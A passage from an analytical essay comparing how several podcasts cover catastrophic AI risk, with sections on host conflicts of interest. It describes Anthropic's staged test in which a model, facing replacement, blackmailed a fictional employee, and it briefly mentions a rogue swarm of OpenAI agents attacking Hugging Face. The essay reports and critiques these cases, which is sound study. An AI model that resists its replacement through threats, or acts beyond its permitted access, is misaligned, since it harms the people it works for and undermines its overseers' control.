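Pinnamaneni is fair to xAI in comparing it with FedEx, which flies nearly 400 cargo flights a day out of Memphis without provoking town meetings. She suggests that people accept the pollution from FedEx because they understand what it does and it employs many of them. Two brothers in Boxtown tell her that the air has been bad for years and that the protest felt a little political. They are more bothered by strangers dumping tires. Ray Lewis, a retired sanitation worker, wants to know how many of his neighbors will get jobs. Pinnamaneni ends by saying that nobody she spoke to there was waiting for a machine god, and that perhaps Colossus 3 could do something about the tires. She met these people by walking up to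 them on a quiet Thursday afternoon, so they can't represent the whole neighborhood, but their answers suggest that not everyone near Colossus wanted it gone.

### Anthropic and the blackmail test

The February 2026 episode on Anthropic comes closest to addressing the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe. Its guest, Gideon Lewis-Kraus, had reported from inside the company for The New Yorker. The description on Search Engine's site begins, "Anthropic hired philosophers to teach its AI to be good." According to the description, "the AI blackmailed a human to keep itself alive" in the company's tests, and the episode will cover whether anyone can actually control it.

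The blackmail test had no real victim, though someone who reads only that description could easily picture one. Anthropic's researchers invented a company and gave the model a job there with access to its email. Some messages revealed that the company was about to replace the model, and others contained a made-up compromising secret about the fictional employee responsible. In some runs, the model threatened to expose the secret unless the employee called off the replacement.

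In the description, only the words "in their tests" hint at the staging. The description doesn't show how much Vogt and Lewis-Kraus told listeners about it in the 52 minutes that followed, and they may well have explained it thoroughly. But many more people see a description than finish an episode, and this one leaves out the fact that matters most for judging the result. It also adds a motive with the phrase "to keep itself alive." The linguist Emily Bender objects to this habit of describing software as if it had acted on its own.

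The test still showed that a model Anthropic had trained to be honest and harmless resorted to blackmail without being told to. One such case refutes the claim that the training reliably prevents this behavior. It is also a reason not to give a similar model a real inbox and a lot of freedom without supervision.

The test can't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use, because the researchers built a situation in which blackmail was an obvious move. It also can't show on its own that the model wanted to survive. Developers train these models on human writing, including many stories about machines that resist being switched off, and a model given the opening of such a story may simply continue it. The model may also have picked up signs that the situation was a test. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. For example, if the blackmail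 continued after they removed the threat of replacement, self-preservation would be a poor explanation.

People who worry about catastrophe have a strong reply. They can say that the motive may not matter, because a model that is only role-playing a villain does the same damage as one that intends harm if the email account is real. This seems right to me about harm but not about prediction, because knowing why a model misbehaves is how we would guess when it will do so again.

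Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team who told Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have "something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk before.

A hype critic could fairly call this an admission that the test was meant to persuade. That purpose doesn't make the result false, just as a crash test filmed by a car maker's critics still shows what happens to the dummy. But it does make the result harder to interpret, because researchers who want a vivid result have a reason to keep adjusting a scenario until they get one, and to talk about that scenario more than the dull ones. Anthropic's commercial interest is mixed, since the story makes its product sound both powerful and untrustworthy. Whatever the company intended, the podcast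 described the vivid part but left out the staging, which is what a policymaker would most need to know about.

*What Is Claude? Anthropic Doesn't Know, Either*, Lewis-Kraus's own magazine report, starts from a much less dramatic description of a large language model as "nothing more than a monumental pile of small numbers". The report's summary describes researchers examining Claude's neurons and running it through psychology experiments.

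The philosophers' work is also mostly about everyday conduct. In a passage from the report that Longreads reproduces, Amanda Askell of Anthropic considers what Claude should tell a user whose dog has died. She wants it to admit that it has no direct experience and say that it understands. She thinks it shouldn't claim that it once nearly lost a dog, because that's a lie, or say coldly that it has no experience of losing one, because its training included a great deal of writing about that. When someone posing as a seven-year-old asked for help finding the farm where his sick dog had gone to live, Claude gently told him to talk to his parents, while ChatGPT told him the dog was dead.

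Claude's tact with a grieving child and its blackmail at a fictional company are both evidence about its character, and neither cancels out the other. Most users will encounter Claude's good behavior in common situations, but that behavior provides little assurance about the rare, higher-stakes situations that the catastrophic-risk claim is about.

Lewis-Kraus answered "No" on another podcast when the host asked whether Anthropic feels in control of what it is building, according to StationLM's *Can Anthropic Control What It's Building?*, a machine-made summary. But control can mean several things. Anthropic can withdraw a model, retrain it or restrict its access, but it can't reliably predict what the model will do in a situation nobody has tried. Withdrawing a model also only helps if staff notice the problem in time.

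### Later episodes in 2026

The two driverless-car episodes of March 2026 concern a kind of AI whose dangers are much easier to count. The first, according to the description on Play Podcasts, answers the question "are the robots actually safer drivers than we are?" Crash records can largely settle that, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to consult. The second covers the Boston campaign and, according to its description, "some very unusual political alliances". In the November episode on Jensen Huang, according to the description on Search Engine's homepage, the world sees a sex scandal, but the drama may really have begun with his fight with Biden.

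None of the later 2026 episodes in these listings has a description that mentions a guest who expects AI to cause human extinction.

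## Comparison with Hard Fork and other podcasts

Vogt's listeners have heard the argument that AI poses an extinction risk mainly from reporters. Hard Fork, a weekly podcast about technology news, interviewed one of the argument's proponents. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, hosted Hard Fork for the paper with Casey Newton, who was Vogt's guest on the first two OpenAI episodes and the one about Sora.

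In *What was Hard Fork?*, Newton (2026) recalls that he and Roose expected to cover cryptocurrency when they pitched the show in 2021. It launched in the fall of 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and for most of its run its "organizing principle" was to understand AI. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were regular guests, and Newton says he and Roose asked them from the beginning how they planned to build their systems safely. Hard Fork ended in September 2026. That month NPR (2026) announced Machine Gods, a twice-weekly successor with the same hosts.

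### What Roose and Newton say about catastrophe

Newton and Roose (2026), in *Introducing Machine Gods*, call their approach "AI realism". They promise to take warnings of catastrophe seriously, as they say they did on Hard Fork, because the people issuing them "have been right about a lot of things for a long time". They admit to regular "doomer moments" but say they have always resisted being doomer journalists, because coverage that makes room only for panic leaves people feeling hopeless. They don't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. They write that dystopia and utopia are both still possible, and that people's choices over the next few years will determine which one arrives.

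Hopelessness is a good reason to cover other things as well, but it doesn't affect whether the warnings are true. The hosts' description of the debate is also a bit convenient. They place skeptics such as Gary Marcus and Emily Bender at one pole and accelerationists, who want the government to speed AI up, at the other. Because neither pole includes people who expect extinction, the two hosts look like moderates even though they find catastrophic-risk claims credible. On a scale from Eliezer Yudkowsky to Bender, they would probably sit closer to Yudkowsky than the word "realism" suggests.

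They suggest that self-interest partly explains both extremes, since a professor may have spent a career on rival methods and an investor may own AI stocks. They don't consider whether self-interest also influences people at AI companies, whose warnings can make their employers' products sound powerful. Self-interest would explain fewer of the warnings from employees who have quit in protest, because many of them gave up very good salaries.

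Vogt made his "somewhat" conditional on AI turning out to be powerful. Roose and Newton are more willing to say that the condition holds.

### The Yudkowsky interview

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. His interview takes up more than 45 minutes of Hard Fork's *Are We Past Peak iPhone?* (September 12, 2025), according to a segment-by-segment outline. He argues that a superintelligence would kill everyone, on purpose or as a side effect of pursuing something else, and that governments should therefore agree to stop making AI more capable.

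He also argues that companies can't fully control even today's models, since some chatbots encourage users to do harmful things, and that they should therefore expect worse from stronger models. The first point is sound, but the second needs more support, because a chatbot that flatters a troubled user is failing in a different way from a system that plans against its makers. Still, the argument connects the kind of harm Vogt usually covers to the danger from stronger models, which he mostly doesn't discuss.

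Much of the conversation is about politics, including the Trump administration's wish to move faster on AI, Nvidia's lobbying against limits on chip sales to China, and what event might change leaders' minds. Yudkowsky is wary of allies whose main worry is something like job loss. He rejects violence against researchers because it wouldn't stop the technology worldwide and would make a treaty harder to get.

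The critic named in the outline is Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who dismisses people like Yudkowsky as an "apocalypse cult". Yudkowsky replies that such critics have no technical plan for controlling a superintelligence. That works against Andreessen, who wants to build AI quickly, but not against someone like Cal Newport, who thinks superintelligence is a long way off and so doesn't need a plan yet. The Hard Fork show notes do link to an article called "AI as Normal Technology, revisited". The title refers to a much better objection than Andreessen's, the argument by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did.

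Even with a weak opponent, the format required a person who holds the belief to explain it and answer follow-up questions. In the Search Engine episodes on OpenAI, by contrast, Newton had spoken for the worried former employees.

### The same events on both shows

Roose and Newton interviewed Sam Altman in November 2023, two days before OpenAI's board fired him. Newton wrote in Platformer that Altman had suggested the conversation, which was to be about AI's long-term future. The hosts asked about copyright, open-source development, how to build AI responsibly and how to avoid worst-case scenarios. Newton found the firing "as stunning as anyone" did.

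Covering the industry every week had given Hard Fork's hosts access to Altman but no warning of what was about to happen. Newton's list of topics doesn't include whether anyone could remove Altman, which became the most important question about OpenAI within days. Vogt built his episode around that question two weeks later. He had the advantage of knowing how the story came out, but he also chose a question that stayed relevant after the news had passed.

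Hard Fork and Search Engine released episodes about Sora a week apart. In Hard Fork's *Sora and the Infinite Slop Feeds* (October 3, 2025), the hosts discussed the app alongside video products from Google and Meta, according to an outline. The episode also included a psychotherapist who had treated ChatGPT as a patient and a segment on the week's messes. Search Engine devoted a whole 50-minute episode to Sora on October 10, and Vogt asked how OpenAI in particular had come to make such an app.

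The choice of question affects the answer. Newton told Vogt that OpenAI was turning into Facebook, partly because it had hired so many people from there. But if Google and Meta released AI video products at around the same time, competition may explain Sora at least as well as that hiring does, which is easier to see from the Hard Fork comparison. Vogt's narrower question makes the gap between OpenAI's stated mission and its product more noticeable, and he was sharper about that gap than a roundup of new products would usually allow.

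Vogt's position as an outsider seems to make him more skeptical about how companies behave and more dependent on his guest for what the technology will do. He can decide for himself that threatening departing employees is wrong, but he needs help with a forecast of superintelligence, and in 2024 he did not ask Newton for evidence to support his. Newton described superintelligence as close, while Sruthi Pinnamaneni's reporting in the data-center episodes, which relied on other sources, presented it as a sales pitch and almost a religion. The technology had not changed enough in a year to explain the difference, but the show's reporter and sources had changed.

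Roose was better able to check Newton's claims in one respect, since he follows the same models every week and could catch a mistake. But the two describe themselves as closely aligned on AI, so Hard Fork's hosts were also unlikely to give a skeptic's reply.

### Newton's double role and the Forkiverse

Newton's influence on Search Engine goes beyond AI. In May 2024, he told Vogt on the air about the fediverse, a network of independently run social sites whose users can follow one another. Vogt promised to look into it if enough listeners wrote in, a promise he later described to Dot Social as "kind of a dodge". More listeners wrote in than for almost any other episode.

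In his narration for Search Engine's *The Fediverse Experiment* (2026), Vogt says that his guest, Newton, is very good at explaining the internet, so when Newton struggled to explain the fediverse, Vogt wondered whether the subject was too dense for the show. If Vogt judges AI stories the same way, how well Newton explains them helps determine which ones the show covers, as well as how they sound.

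The three hosts then built their own site, the Forkiverse. Roose had an OpenAI agent called Operator buy the web address and do most of the setup, which took about 20 minutes, on a hosting plan that cost $89 a month. Vogt is impressed. He says some tech journalists avoid AI because they think they'll "get a moral stain", whereas Roose is a tinkerer who "thinks by doing". An outline of *Can We Build a Better Social Network?* lists Newton as moderator, Roose as technology chief and Vogt as growth officer. Hard Fork released that episode on January 13, 2026, four days after Search Engine had released it under a different title.

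The site attracted tens of thousands of users. According to Prodromou in *Evan Prodromou on "Search Engine"*, the hosts plan to close it on December 31, 2026, because their enjoyment and sense of mission no longer justify the cost and the work of moderating it. Prodromou works on the fediverse at the Social Web Foundation, and Vogt's team interviewed him several times.

None of this makes Newton wrong about AI, but a listener who hears similar views on Hard Fork and Search Engine has often heard them from him both times. A host probably also finds it harder to press a guest who is a collaborator, particularly when the two have spent a year on a project and share an audience.

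### Disclosures

Newton discloses his main conflict of interest in Platformer's *Ethics policy*, last updated on February 21, 2026. His boyfriend became a software engineer at Anthropic in January 2025, and they got engaged in February 2026. They live together and share household expenses but otherwise keep their finances separate. The policy says the boyfriend won't be a source or pass on confidential information. Newton also commits to linking to the disclosure at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry.

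He did so in June 2025 in Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, about an interview with Altman before nearly 700 people, and again in September 2026 in his farewell to Hard Fork. The column introducing Machine Gods opens without the line, though the site's menu links to the policy. The relationship also matters for Hard Fork, whose episode *The A.I. Jobpocalypse*, from just after Memorial Day 2025, includes an interview with Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's product chief.

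The hosts' other conflict came from their employer, the Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late December 2023 over the use of its articles to train AI. Willison's *OpenAI and journalism* links to OpenAI's first public response. Claims Journal reported that the Times also sued Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, in December 2025. Roose disclosed the lawsuits in the 2026 Hard Fork episode *Jonathan Haidt Strikes Again*.

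Neither conflict existed when Newton first talked to Vogt about OpenAI:

| Search Engine episode with Newton | Times suing OpenAI? | Partner at Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|
| December 1, 2023, on Altman's firing | Not yet | Not yet |
| October 25, 2024, on trusting OpenAI | Yes | Not yet |
| October 10, 2025, on Sora | Yes | Yes |
| January 9, 2026, on the Forkiverse | Yes | Yes |

Disclosure mattered most in the Sora episode, because Newton was criticizing OpenAI while his podcast's owner was suing the company and his boyfriend worked for its rival. Both ties could bias him against OpenAI. Search Engine's notes for the episode recommend Newton's newsletter and podcast but mention neither tie. Podcast hosts often make disclosures aloud, so the notes alone don't prove that listeners weren't told, but listeners would check the notes to find out who Newton is. Newton's policy covers his own columns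 and doesn't mention guest appearances, so disclosure was up to Vogt's team.

In the Forkiverse episode, Newton jokes that he is glad he chose a boyfriend who is a software engineer, but doesn't name the employer. By the show's chronology, he said this a few months before January 2025, so his boyfriend hadn't started at Anthropic yet. His boyfriend had worked there for a year when the episode came out, but the episode wasn't about Anthropic.

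There is little sign that either tie changed what Newton told Vogt. His case about Sora relied mostly on products anyone could look up, and he had a low opinion of OpenAI's management before his boyfriend took the job. The disclosure would have let listeners judge for themselves whether the ties influenced him.

### Three other podcasts

Gideon Lewis-Kraus appeared on both Search Engine and NPR's Fresh Air in February 2026. The two interviews and his New Yorker article draw on the same reporting, so hearing or reading all three helps explain his account of Anthropic but adds no independent support for it. That support would have to come from another reporter with similar access, or from a researcher outside the company who had tried to reproduce its tests.

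The Last Invention, a series about AI hosted by Gregory Warner, devoted an episode, *The AI Doomers* (2025), to people who expect catastrophe. The episode promises "the best case for the worst case scenario". Andy Mills, one of the reporters, says he had many conversations with doomers and chose the two interviews that best summed up their case, with Soares and with Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety start-up Conjecture.

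The episode begins in the 1980s with the Extropians, a group of futurists who hoped technology would overcome death. Yudkowsky joined their email list as a teenager and spent years urging people to build superintelligence before he decided that nobody could control it. Leahy says he was an accelerationist from age 16 to 19 and compares it to an emo phase. Soares says he is still optimistic about most technology, including nuclear power and supersonic passenger jets.

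This history is a good answer to the claim that doomers simply dislike technology. It also helps the hype critics, because in this account doomers and boosters grew out of the same email list. A common origin doesn't settle which of them is right. A summary of *The Last Invention* quotes Leahy's main argument, a question about making something smarter than yourself that you can't control: "why would you expect this to go well?" The question is effective, but it depends on the assumptions that such a thing can be built and that control will fail, and a skeptic would contest both. No skeptic is credited as a speaker on the episode, although another episode in the series could respond.

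On Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, by contrast, Bender and Alex Hanna play clips of people they disagree with and interrupt them. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) does this with a panel on extinction that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted. Their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, objects to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. She says that nuclear weapons exist and everyone understands that people decide whether to use them, whereas talk of superintelligence shifts responsibility from companies to an imaginary being. Bender adds that nuclear treaties were promises between governments about their own conduct, while an AI treaty would have to cover private companies.

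Bender's objection isn't very strong, because governments already make treaties about private industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires its members to open commercial chemical plants to inspection. Maréchal also claims an "overwhelming scientific consensus" that fears of extinction are baseless, moments after Hanna names Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the field's most prominent researchers, as people who hold those fears.

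The hosts are better on responsibility. When one panelist, David Krueger, says the danger comes from agents that act on their own, Bender describes these as "synthetic text extruding machines" connected to other software so that they take random actions. Hanna asks who connected them and what they were allowed to control. By October, Newton and Roose were writing about a rogue swarm of OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. That attack makes Krueger's worry look much more reasonable, and "random" describes it poorly. Hanna's question is still one of the first an investigator would ask.
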